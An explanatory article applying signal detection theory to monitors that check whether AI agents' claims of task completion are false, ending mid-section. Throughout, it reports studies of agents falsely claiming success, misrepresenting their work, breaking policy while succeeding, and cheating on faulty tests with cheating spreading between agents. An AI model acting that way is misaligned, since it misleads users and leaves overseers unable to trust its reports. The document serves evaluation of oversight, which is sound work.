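# Judging whether AI agents finished their tasks: signal detection analysis of monitors

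## What a monitor of completion claims decides, and how its errors are counted

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by acting in a software environment, for example by querying databases, filling in forms, running code or sending messages. When it stops, it normally reports the status of the task. A report that the task is done is a completion claim, and some completion claims are false. A monitor is anything that checks these claims. Signal detection theory, a set of statistical methods for studying yes-or-no decisions based on imperfect evidence, provides ways to measure how well a monitor does this.

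An airline's customer-service agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card, but the airline's database has no record of this. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses this example to introduce a study of 9,876 simulated customer-service runs, and calls the mismatch "false success". The agent did not crash, refuse or hand over to a human, so the customer believes the matter is closed and nobody has a reason to check.

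An agent can claim success by filling in a field as well as by writing a sentence. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that write code to make a robot handle objects, the agent ends an attempt by calling a function named "done", with a written report and a separate field for whether it claims success. Three agents had 75 attempts each and ended 72, 63 and 54 of them this way. A budget limit can cut off an attempt before the agent has reported anything. The monitor judges only claims of success, so the count excludes attempts in which the agent makes no claim or admits failure.

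The monitor may be a language model that reads the transcript, a program that queries the database, a classifier trained on earlier runs, or a person. Any of these monitors either flags the claim as false or lets it stand. Since the claim is either true or false, there are four possible outcomes. If the refund never went through, flagging the claim is a hit and letting it stand is a miss. If the refund did go through, flagging the claim is a false alarm and letting it stand is a correct pass.

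Suppose that 70 of 1,000 completion claims are false. This 7% rate is realistic for customer service, where Advani counted 616 false successes and 8,146 real ones. The rate leaves out 361 failed runs with ambiguous closing messages and assumes that every successful run ended in a claim. Suppose also that the monitor flags 60% of the false claims and passes 90% of the true ones.

| | Claim is false | Claim is true | Total |
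|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags it | 42 hits | 93 false alarms | 135 |
| Monitor lets it stand | 28 misses | 837 correct passes | 865 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

All the basic measures come from these four counts.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | false claims ÷ all claims | 70/1,000 = 7% |
| Sensitivity (also recall, hit rate) | hits ÷ all false claims | 42/70 = 60% |
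| Specificity | correct passes ÷ all true claims | 837/930 = 90% |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms ÷ all true claims | 93/930 = 10% |
| Positive predictive value (also precision) | hits ÷ all flags | 42/135 = 31% |
| Negative predictive value | correct passes ÷ all unflagged claims | 837/865 = 96.8% |
| Accuracy | correct verdicts ÷ all claims | 879/1,000 = 87.9% |
| Youden's J | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.50 |

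Advani's 616 false successes are 7% of the completion claims and 35.6% of the failed runs. Only the 7% is a base rate in the sense used here, because a monitor judges completion claims, most of which are true, rather than runs already known to have failed.

Sensitivity and specificity are the rates of correct verdicts among false claims and among true claims, while the predictive values are the rates of correct verdicts among flagged claims and among unflagged claims. Someone looking at a flag knows the verdict but not whether the claim is true, and so needs the positive predictive value. In the example it is 31%, so more than two in three flags fall on true claims. A reader can easily mistake "the monitor catches 60% of false claims" for "a flagged claim is 60% likely to be false", which nearly doubles the real figure. The predictive values also carry over less well to new settings. *Foundational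 Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that, for medical tests, sensitivity and specificity are generally considered stable for a given test, whereas predictive values change with how common the condition is.

The negative predictive value of 96.8% is only about 4 percentage points higher than the share of all claims that were true, which was 93%.

### What accuracy hides

The monitor's accuracy is 87.9%, while a monitor that never flags anything reaches 93% on the same claims. Compared with this silent monitor, every hit corrects one error and every false alarm introduces one. With 42 hits and 93 false alarms, the monitor therefore gives 51 more wrong verdicts, which puts its accuracy 5.1 percentage points lower. At the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be more accurate than the silent monitor only if more than one claim in seven were false.

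Much better detectors have the same problem. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, works through a drug test with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, given to 1,000 employees of whom 20 use drugs. The test classifies 950 employees correctly, 30 fewer than if everyone were simply declared clean.

Accuracy also counts the two kinds of error together. The monitor in the example makes 121 errors, 28 misses and 93 false alarms. Another monitor could miss 7 false claims and raise 114 false alarms. A third could miss all 70 false claims and flag 51 true ones. All three have an accuracy of 87.9%, although the second catches nine in ten false claims and the third catches none.

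This matters when someone has to choose between monitors. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compared two judges of safety violations on 1,000 samples, 8.3% of them violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations with a specificity of 85%, and Judge B caught 57% with a specificity of 92%. Accuracy favours B, by 90% to 85%. Youden's J favours A, by 0.61 to 0.49. (A judge that never reported a violation would have scored 91.7% and beaten both on accuracy.)

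Youden's J is sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate, and it does not depend on the base rate. It is zero for any monitor that flags true and false claims equally often, whether it flags none of them, all of them or a random third. The silent monitor therefore scores 0, and the monitor in the example scores 0.50. Collot and colleagues recommend J or balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity (0.75 in the example). The two measures rank monitors identically.

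Their argument concerns judges whose verdicts are used to compare how often different models misbehave. J is a less obvious choice for someone who must act on each verdict, because it gives equal weight to a point of sensitivity and a point of specificity. Among the 1,000 claims, a ten-point change in sensitivity affects the verdicts on 7 claims, while the same change in specificity affects 93. A missing refund and a needless check are also seldom equally harmful.

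### Which class is positive

All figures above and below treat a false completion as the positive class, much as a medical test treats the disease. Many papers on agents treat success as the positive class instead, which swaps sensitivity with specificity and precision with negative predictive value. Under that convention, the monitor in the example would have a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 60%, a precision of 96.8% and a negative predictive value of 31%. Its false-positive rate would be 40%, the share of false claims that it accepted.

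Accuracy and J stay the same when the positive and negative classes are swapped, but the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, changes. For the same monitor, F1 is 0.41 when false completions are the positive class and 0.93 when successes are.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors for agents that operate a computer through its screen, and it counts success as positive. One of its baselines is a vision-language model that judges a run in a single pass. That model's results on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, convert as follows.

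| As reported, success positive | With false completion positive | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Specificity | 75.0% |
| False-positive rate | Miss rate (1 − sensitivity) | 27.9% |
| Precision | Negative predictive value | 68.2% |
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 73.4% |

Sensitivity is therefore 72.1%. The positive predictive value also depends on how many runs failed. The reported precision implies that about 56% did, which gives a positive predictive value of roughly 78%. This is far above the 31% in the refund example, despite the lower specificity, because failure was much more common.

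Two details limit the conversion. First, the rates cover every run that the benchmark's own checker marked as failed, whether or not the agent had claimed success, so the 72.1% only approximates sensitivity to false claims. Second, the VeriCUA monitor, unlike the baseline, may abstain, and it did so on 22% of the OSWorld runs. Sun and colleagues count an abstention as a verdict of failure, so each one becomes a flag when false completions are the positive class.

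Readers can take a result to mean its opposite if they mistake which outcome a paper counts as positive. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that its monitor reduces false positives to near zero. In that paper, a false positive is a failed run that the monitor credits as a success, whereas in fault detection it is a false alarm. On 140 runs labeled by in-house experts, the false-positive rate was 0.01 and the false-negative rate was 0.32, so the monitor caught 99% of the failures but rejected about a third of the successful runs. Those rejections are false alarms in the fault-detection sense, though the trade-off may still be a good one.

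*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that audit other models' recommendations. It counts rejection as the positive verdict, so its false-alarm rate has the same meaning as here. However, it uses "sensitivity" for d′, the separation between the evidence for flawed and for sound work, and states that this is not recall. Before comparing numbers from papers on monitors, readers should check which verdict each paper counts as positive and what it means by "sensitivity". Usually it is enough to find out whether a "false positive" is an accepted failure or a rejected success.

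### Where signal detection theory comes from

McClelland traces signal detection theory to the military problem of spotting aircraft by radar. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox set it out for electronic signals in 1954, and Tanner and Swets applied it to human vision the same year. Green and Swets wrote a book on it, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). Psychophysics is the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. Radiology was among the first medical fields to use the theory, and Lusted showed in a 1971 paper that it was useful for assessing both radiologists and their examination systems. Swets, Dawes and Monahan argued in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (2000) that the same analysis fits yes-or-no diagnosis in general, from screening for HIV to checking aircraft wings for cracks.

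Signal detection theory adds to the table of four outcomes a distinction between how well an observer can tell two things apart (measured by d′) and how readily the observer says yes (the criterion). The observer's evidence varies in strength, and the observer says yes when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold increases both hits and false alarms without making the observer any better at telling the cases apart.

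Even balanced accuracy does not show whether a monitor accepts too many claims or too few. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can distinguish requests that need a tool from those that don't. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The models distinguished the cases about equally well but needed opposite corrections. Similarly, a monitor that accepts nearly every refund as completed can have the same balanced accuracy as one that queries most of them. Moving the threshold for accepting a claim may help either monitor, but it will not help a monitor that cannot distinguish the evidence for true claims from the evidence for false ones.

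## Defining a false completion and labelling the test set

A monitor's measured sensitivity and specificity depend on the test set as well as on the monitor. The test set's builders must decide which runs to include, what counts as a finished task, and where to get the reference labels, which are the verdicts the test treats as correct.

### Which runs belong in the test set

Agent benchmarks score every run as a success or a failure, but many failed runs end with the agent admitting that it could not do the task. These failures can be found without a monitor, and including them in the test set usually makes the monitor look better than it is.

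Advani separated failed runs in which the agent admitted failure from those in which it claimed success. The runs came from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a set of simulated airline, retail and telecom service tasks, and covered eight families of models. The benchmark's program compares the final state of the simulated environment with the expected one, which shows whether a run failed but not what the agent told the customer. Advani therefore sorted the failed runs by their closing messages, using two lists of text patterns. The claim list contains phrases such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set". The admission list contains phrases such as "I cannot", "unable to process" and "shall I proceed", along with announcements of a transfer to a human. A failed run is a false success if its closing message matches only the claim list, an honest failure if it matches only the admission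 list, and ambiguous if it matches both or neither. There were 753 honest failures and 616 false successes.

To check the patterns, Advani had 200 of these runs labelled by hand. The patterns had classified half of them as false successes and half as honest failures. Annotators gave their own label before seeing the pattern-based one, and the two labels matched on 91.5% of the runs. GPT-5's labels, based on the same definitions, matched the human labels on only 83.5%. Annotators called the run ambiguous in 11 of their 17 disagreements with the patterns.

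The check left out the runs that the patterns had already marked as ambiguous, and some of those must be plain claims. For example, the message "I am sorry for the delay. Your refund has been processed" matches both lists. Dropping such runs removes real false completions from the test. A person could have read the 361 closing messages instead. Advani also counted every successful run as a true claim without applying the patterns to it. The original tau-bench includes requests that the agent should refuse, and an agent that correctly refuses one succeeds without claiming to have done anything. If tau2-bench keeps such tasks, some of the runs counted as true claims contain no claim.

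Honest failures make a monitor look better than it is because they are easy to spot. Advani had five language models judge runs, each with five different prompts. A randomly chosen honest failure got a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen false success 70% to 82% of the time, depending on the combination of model and prompt.

The monitor from the earlier example flags 42 of 70 false claims and 93 of 930 true ones. If we add 85 honest failures, which is about Advani's ratio, and the monitor flags 80 of them, it catches 122 of 155 failed runs. Its apparent sensitivity rises from 60% to 79% and its positive predictive value from 31% to 57%, but it still misses 28 false claims.

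Something similar shows up in the results of Sun and colleagues. Their VeriCUA monitor rejected between 86% and 95% of all failed runs, depending on the environment, but only about 80% of the failed runs that the agent had reported as complete. (The 80% figure uses a subset of the Android phone tasks, so the two sets of runs are not quite the same.)

Advani's second corpus shows that a filter can also remove too much. It comes from AppWorld, where coding agents carry out tasks in simulated personal apps and finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so claims can be found without text patterns. Advani excluded 3,120 runs that ended without any status, which is right for a monitor of claims. Advani also excluded two agent designs that write "success" every time they finish. That suits a study of agents' self-assessment, but a deployed monitor would have to judge those claims too.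 Because the remaining corpus contains only failed runs, results on it measure how well a detector tells false claims from admitted failures, and give little information about how well it tells false claims from true ones.

### What counts as done

In tau2-bench, a task is done when the environment ends in the state the task's designer expected. This works for a refund because it either appears in the database or doesn't. Many web tasks have no single correct end state. For these, Rosset and colleagues asked annotators whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

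Labelling a task as completed or failed requires many rules. Rosset and colleagues assume that users will accept $5.95 rounded to $6 and, unless they have said otherwise, a restaurant table booked through a different site, but not an unrequested warranty or an invented fact. If a login wall stops the agent, they label the outcome a failure even when the agent did everything right, and they record its good conduct in a separate process score. For a monitor of completion claims, an agent stopped by the login wall makes a false claim if it says "done" and no claim if it reports the wall.

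Side effects are easy to overlook because nobody can list them all in advance. One agent, asked to compare shipping costs for a coolant sensor on two sites, also put the sensor in the shopping cart. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that a state check cover both the parts of the environment that the task should change and the parts it should leave alone.

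When an agent completes only part of a task, the label depends on what the agent claimed. Suppose a user asks for a flight and a hotel, and the agent books only the flight. "Everything is booked" is false, while "I booked the flight, but the hotel was full" is an honest report. The label is less obvious when the agent does the work but doesn't deliver it. An annotator for Rosset and colleagues at first gave credit to an agent that had found a list of Brooklyn neighborhood maps, then noticed that the final answer didn't include it.

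Labels can also be too strict. An early version of Rosset and colleagues' monitor, which wrote its own criteria for each task, required ticket information and links when the user had asked only to find a live music event and songs by its artists. Sun and colleagues instruct their monitor to require only what the task implies, but to take quantities literally. When a user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips, their monitor rejected the run, while both baseline monitors accepted it.

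The hardest cases are those in which the agent reaches the right result by breaking the rules. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this "corrupt success". They ran three models on the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench and had GPT-5 examine the runs for six kinds of violation:

- actions that break policy
- false statements about policy
- claims about actions that don't match the actions taken
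- invented data
- disregard for the user's stated wishes
- unanswered questions

Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs contained at least one violation. A manual review of all 131 such airline runs confirmed violations in 94% to 95% of them, depending on the model.

Counting procedural violations as failures would greatly change a test set's labels. Mistral-Large-3 failed 32% of its retail runs by the benchmark's own standard and 84% when any violation counted as failure. That stricter standard goes too far for a monitor of completion claims, because "your refund is done" is still true even if the agent skipped an authorization step. It is better to record procedural violations in a separate label.

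Some corrupt successes contain false claims, though. Advani describes corrupt and false successes as disjoint because the benchmark passed the corrupt ones and failed the false ones. Yet Cao and colleagues found that, in runs the benchmark scored as successes, GPT-5 repeatedly agreed to carry out an action and then never issued the command. If the agent then told the customer that the action was done, it made a false claim that the end-state label doesn't capture.

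### Labels from state checks

A program that reads the database gives the same verdict every time, costs little to run, and is unaffected by the agent's confident wording, but its verdicts are only as good as its specification of the correct state.

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of the tau-bench airline tasks, slightly more than an agent built on GPT-4o. *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025) explains this with the example of a customer who wants to cancel a non-refundable ticket and get a refund. A competent agent looks up the ticket and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so it passes. This flaw matters more for monitors because, if the check looks only at the database, an agent that announces a refund without doing anything will also pass, and the test set will record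 a false completion as a true one.

Answer keys also contain mistakes. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of a public agent leaderboard, reports known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes a version reduced to 26 tasks because of problems such as wrong passenger details and keys that require cancellations the airline's policy forbids. *SABER* (2025) found underspecified retail tasks, such as an instruction to pay with "the credit card" for a customer who has several on file, and released a corrected version of the benchmark. Cao and colleagues traced some accidental successes to the simulated user, which occasionally confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could act.

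Software tests have similar faults. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that experts had already screened for unfair tests, with three reviewers per problem. An audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, most of them tests that reject correct solutions:

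- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded particular details of implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions, so working solutions without that function failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

Even if none of the unaudited problems is flawed, about 16% of the full set is. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had put the error rate at 5% to 10%. The tests also err in the other direction, by passing incorrect work. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of the problems without producing a correct fix.

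Test errors distort a monitor's score by penalizing correct judgments. Accepting an agent's claim counts as a miss if the test rejected a correct solution, and flagging a claim counts as a false alarm if the test passed a wrong one.

### Labels from people

People can apply the standard of the reasonable user and judge tasks that no program can check, but they sometimes disagree. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 smartphone runs, with two to four students per run. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time on average, and the students settled their disagreements by discussion.

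Agreement rates give a rough idea of how often a single annotator is wrong. If two annotators err independently at the same rate e, they agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e). Agreement of 88.4% then implies that each is wrong about 6% of the time. Discussing disagreements should make the final labels more accurate than this, but it can't fix a mistake that every annotator makes, because no one disagrees.

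Rosset and colleagues provide evidence that annotators share mistakes. Their external annotators labelled 106 web runs, with two annotators per run, and disagreed about the outcome of 22. After seeing the monitor's verdict and reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure. Agreement between the annotators and the monitor, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, rose from 0.39 to 0.63.

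These changes may be corrections, or they may reflect anchoring, in which people move toward a judgment they have already seen. Some were clearly corrections. One annotator had agreed that an agent found the cheapest Porsche meeting certain conditions, then learned from the monitor's reasoning that the same search results included a cheaper one. But every annotator saw the monitor's real verdict, so the study can't show how many would also have been swayed by bad reasoning. Giving some annotators deliberately wrong reasoning would help answer that. Until then, a monitor can be tested fairly only against labels made before the annotators saw its output.

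The definition of done also causes disagreement. AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 web runs labelled by experts, who agreed with each other 89.3% of the time. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 of the runs labelled as successes and rejected 8. In one of the 8, the task was to open the item whose picture is a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose one with a mobile screenshot. That looks like a labelling error, but in other cases the reviewer and the original labellers may have applied different standards. One person's review of 30 runs is too little evidence to show how much each explanation contributes.

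### Labels by construction

A tester can also create failures deliberately, so the correct label is known in advance. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) makes 96 retail tasks from tau2-bench impossible, for example by removing something the task requires or demanding two incompatible results. Any claim to have completed one of these tasks is false. Each impossible task has a feasible version, which shows whether a monitor merely distrusts a certain type of request. A claim to have completed the feasible version still needs checking, since the agent may fail at that too.

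Another method is to alter the agent's report instead of the task. Advani took 50 honest failures and had GPT-4o rewrite their closing messages as confident claims of success, leaving the recorded actions unchanged.

Testers can construct as many false claims as they need, including kinds that rarely occur naturally, but constructed failures are less realistic. When a tester rewrites an agent's last message to claim success, the earlier steps still come from an agent that knew it had failed, whereas an agent that makes a false claim on its own may have shown no sign of trouble. A monitor may therefore be more or less sensitive to constructed failures than to natural ones. Because the tester chooses how many failures to construct, their share of the test set does not indicate the base rate in deployment.

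### What label errors do to the measured rates

Suppose first that label errors are independent of the monitor's errors. The monitor is then just as likely to flag a mislabelled true claim as any other true claim, and the same holds among false claims. Let q be the share of claims labelled false that really are false, and r the share of claims labelled true that really are true. Then:

measured sensitivity = q × sensitivity + (1 − q) × false-alarm rate

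measured specificity = r × specificity + (1 − r) × miss rate

Adding the two and subtracting one gives a simple result for Youden's J:

measured J = (q + r − 1) × J

Independent labelling errors therefore shrink J toward zero and make any useful monitor look worse than it is. When false claims are rare, r stays close to 1 and almost all of the shrinkage comes from q, because even a small percentage of true claims mislabelled as false can equal or outnumber the claims that are actually false.

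If the labels and the monitor are wrong about the same claims, the measured rates can instead be too high. The table is for 1,000 claims, 20 of them false, and a monitor with a true sensitivity of 60% and a true specificity of 90%. The monitor flags 12 false claims and 98 true ones.

| Reference labels | Claims labelled false | Of these, flagged | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
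| All correct | 20 | 12 | 60% | 90.0% |
| 20 true claims labelled false, independently of the monitor | 40 | 14 | 35% | 90.0% |
| 20 true claims labelled false, all of them flagged by the monitor | 40 | 32 | 80% | 91.9% |
| 8 false claims labelled true, all of them missed by the monitor | 12 | 12 | 100% | 90.1% |

Each of these label sets is at least 98% accurate, but the same monitor's measured sensitivity can range from 35% to 100% depending on which set is used, while its measured specificity hardly changes. In one set, 20 true claims chosen at random are wrongly labelled false. A perfect monitor would correctly accept all 20, so its measured sensitivity against that set would be only 50%.

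Labels that are good enough for a balanced test set may be useless for a realistic one, because labelling errors distort measured sensitivity more when failures are rare. Failures make up 47% of the runs labelled by Wang and colleagues. If 6% of their labels were still wrong, the error rate estimated for a single annotator, a monitor with the same true rates would have a measured sensitivity of about 57% on those runs. At the 7% base rate of the refund example, its measured sensitivity would be 37%.

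Labels and monitor are likely to be wrong on the same runs when they rely on the same evidence. If a language model labels runs from the transcript that the monitor also reads, a confident closing message may mislead both, and the false claims that the monitor misses will not be counted. Advani's detectors have a version of this problem because they learn from the same text that was matched against patterns to define false success. To test for this, Advani hid the closing message from a detector. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random false completion gets a higher suspicion score than a random true one, fell only from 0.932 to 0.924, so the detector was not simply reproducing the patterns.

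Independent labelling errors can distort results just as much. On OSWorld's desktop tasks, Sun and colleagues' monitor accepted 28 of the 201 runs that the official checker had failed, which gives a sensitivity of 86%. They concluded that the checker was wrong about roughly 18 of the 28. Removing those 18 runs from the failures would raise the sensitivity to about 95%.

That correction is one-sided. It covers only the runs on which the monitor and checker disagree, not those on which they agree but may both be wrong, so it can only improve the monitor's score. The monitor is also not always right when the two disagree. In a separate audit of 814 recorded runs, Sun and colleagues found 81 on which the monitor and benchmark disagreed. They asked a model from a different family to judge those runs without seeing either verdict. It agreed with the monitor on 51 and with the benchmark on 20, and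 could not decide on 10.

A fairer audit starts by checking every claim labelled false, whatever the monitor's verdict. There are few of these when the base rate is low, and in the table's example, checking 40 claims would remove all 20 wrong labels. False claims labelled as true are harder to find because they are mixed in with hundreds of correctly labelled ones. To find them, a reviewer has to check a random sample of the claims labelled true, using evidence that neither the monitor nor the original labeller used.

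## Estimating how often claims are false, and what a flag is then worth

How much a flag is worth depends on the monitor and on the base rate, the share of completion claims that are false. A tester can estimate the base rate by labeling a random sample of claims. Published studies more often report the share of failed runs that ended in a false claim, which is a different and usually much larger number.

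### The share of failures and the share of claims

The two numbers differ widely in Advani's customer-service runs. The false-claim counts for airline and retail were reconstructed from rounded percentages, so they may be off by a few.

| Domain | Failed runs | Share of failures with a false claim | False claims | True claims | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 of 1,797 | 45% | 177 | 1,404 | 11% |
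| Retail | 895 of 4,029 | 47% | 424 | 3,134 | 12% |
| Telecom | 442 of 4,050 | 3% | 15 | 3,608 | 0.4% |
| All | 1,730 of 9,876 | 36% | 616 | 8,146 | 7% |

If every successful run ends in a claim, the odds that a claim is false are the product of two factors:

false claims ÷ true claims = (failed runs ÷ successful runs) × share of failures with a false claim

The odds of failure in telecom are a little under half those in airline, and the share of failures with a false claim is about 13 times lower, so the odds that a claim is false are about 30 times lower. The pooled rate of 7% doesn't describe any of the three domains.

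These rates use the two approximations mentioned earlier. They leave out the ambiguous failures and count every success as a claim. If all 361 ambiguous runs had ended in false claims, the overall base rate would be 10.7% instead of 7%. Telecom's base rate is much more sensitive to this and could be as high as 2.6%, because telecom has about 80 ambiguous runs and only 15 clear false claims. If some successful runs made no claim, the true rate would also be higher, but only slightly unless there were many such runs.

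An agent that hides most of its failures can still have a smaller share of false completion claims than a more candid agent that fails more often. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, and checked from the recorded tool calls whether each agent had seen at least one distinctive line of every file. Claude Fable 5 left files unread in 53 of 100 runs and falsely claimed a full review in 39 of those, or 74%. GPT-5.6-terra left files unread in 82 runs and did so in 28, or 34%. Fable looks much less honest by this measure, but it also completed 47 reviews, against 18 for GPT-5.6-terra. If every complete review was reported as complete, 45% of Fable's claims of a full review were false, compared with 61% of GPT-5.6-terra's. A monitor's user should therefore expect a larger share of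 GPT-5.6-terra's claims to be false.

The headline figure from Advani's second corpus, AppWorld, is also a share of failures. Of 1,879 failed runs in which a coding agent recorded a status, 75.8% recorded success. That figure leaves out true claims of success, but Advani's counts of recorded statuses include them. The two agent designs in the corpus recorded success 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those claims were false, which gives a base rate of 71%. The two figures are close only because these agents, built on 2024 models such as GPT-4o, failed so often. An agent that succeeded on 90% of its tasks and recorded success on 75.8% of its failures would have a base rate of about 8%.

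### What moves the base rate

The rate of false claims depends heavily on the agent's model. In Advani's customer-service runs, the share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. If both models had failed at the corpus's average rate of 17.5%, false claims would have occurred in about 3% and 14% of all their runs. Qwen's long reasoning did not help. Advani found that it tended to argue that the requested action must have worked, without checking.

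Failure rates vary at least as much. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists 15 agents whose accuracy on two benchmarks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. If the same 36% of failures were hidden, the base rate would be 64% for the weakest of these agents and 8% for the strongest.

Harder tasks can raise an agent's failure rate while lowering the share of failures it reports as successes. AppWorld agents claimed success on 88.2% of the easiest tasks they failed and 70.1% of the hardest. But agents usually fail more often on hard tasks, so a larger share of their success claims on those tasks can be false. If an agent with these rates failed 20% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones, 18% of its success claims on easy tasks would be false, compared with 41% on hard ones. False claims are mostly not near misses, at least for agents that act in simulated physical spaces. *Done, But Not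 Sure* (2026) found that these agents rarely, if ever, falsely reported success when a task was more than three-quarters done. Some of their false reports came before they had made any progress, and most of the others came at partial progress.

Telecom may have so few false claims because the simulated customer can verify the state of the environment, whereas in airline and retail only the agent can act on it. If an agent says it has fixed a phone that still doesn't work, the customer will probably tell it so before the conversation ends. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, since telecom is the only domain of its kind in the corpus and also differs from the others in other ways.

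The definition of a false claim can change the rate more than any of these factors. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of the 435 work reports they annotated from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used the same collection and found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions. Yang and colleagues counted wrong totals and unsupported technical explanations as well as exaggerated success, and included claims that went beyond the evidence even if nothing proved them false. For a monitor that looks for false completions, the relevant rate would fall somewhere between these two figures.

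The base rate also depends on how silence is counted. In 213 of the 1,140 runs by Smyth and colleagues, the agent neither claimed a full review nor mentioned that it had skipped files. The base rate is 53% if only explicit claims count, and 63% if an unqualified report also counts as a claim of completion.

### Rates from system cards

AI developers now publish related measurements in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests how often a model misrepresents its work in the final report on a coding task. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke dishonesty and doesn't expect the rates to match those in ordinary use, so the comparison between models is more useful than either rate.

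OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and had a monitor classify the results. The monitor raised a low-severity flag on 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol. These tasks are closer to ordinary work, but the flag rates are still not base rates of false completion, because they cover many kinds of misbehaviour besides overclaiming success and can include false alarms. The monitor in the running example flags 13.5% of claims when 7% are false, and it would flag 10% if none were.

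Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's reading of Anthropic's system card, puts the rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet Fable falsely claimed a full review in 39 of 100 runs by Smyth and colleagues. Both numbers can be right because the tasks differ. An operator who used 4.6% as the base rate for file reviews would expect far too few false claims.

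### False claims that cluster

Agents that work together can influence each other's behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code that six neighbours submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

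Vaid measured cheating rather than completion claims, but the two are closely related, since a cheating agent submits code as finished when it only appears to pass. The result also depends on the model. The networks used GPT-5.6-luna, whereas in a smaller experiment Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Where behavior does spread, an average base rate hides two very different groups. Catching the first agent that cheats may not stop the spread. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record still cheated.

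Clustering also makes a sample less informative. A thousand claims from ten teams of agents may come from only ten largely independent histories, so a tester should sample from many teams, tasks and days.

### How many claims to label

Even when claims are independent, a usable estimate of the base rate requires many labels. Measuring a base rate of 7% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 625 randomly chosen claims. At telecom's rate of 0.4%, a sample of 200 has a 44% chance of containing no false claims. Such a sample would still be compatible with a base rate of up to 1.5%.

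Labelling errors also make the base rate harder to estimate when false claims are rare. If the labels wrongly marked one true telecom claim in a hundred as false, the measured base rate would more than triple. The sample must also be chosen independently of the monitor's verdict. Operators tend to label claims that somebody flagged or complained about, and false claims are much more common among these than among claims in general.

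### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds that a flagged claim is false are the ratio of hits to false alarms. The number of hits is the sensitivity times the number of false claims, and the number of false alarms is the false-alarm rate times the number of true claims. Dividing the first by the second gives Bayes' rule in odds form:

odds that a flagged claim is false = likelihood ratio × odds that any claim is false

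The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. For the monitor in the running example, it is 60% ÷ 10%, or 6. With 70 false claims and 930 true ones, the odds that a claim is false are 70 to 930 before a flag. A flag multiplies those odds by 6, giving 420 to 930, the same ratio as 42 hits to 93 false alarms. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability, which here is the positive predictive value of 31% found earlier.

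For claims the monitor doesn't flag, the multiplier is the miss rate divided by the specificity, here 40% ÷ 90%, or 0.44. The table applies both multipliers to Advani's three domains, assuming that the monitor's sensitivity and specificity don't vary across domains.

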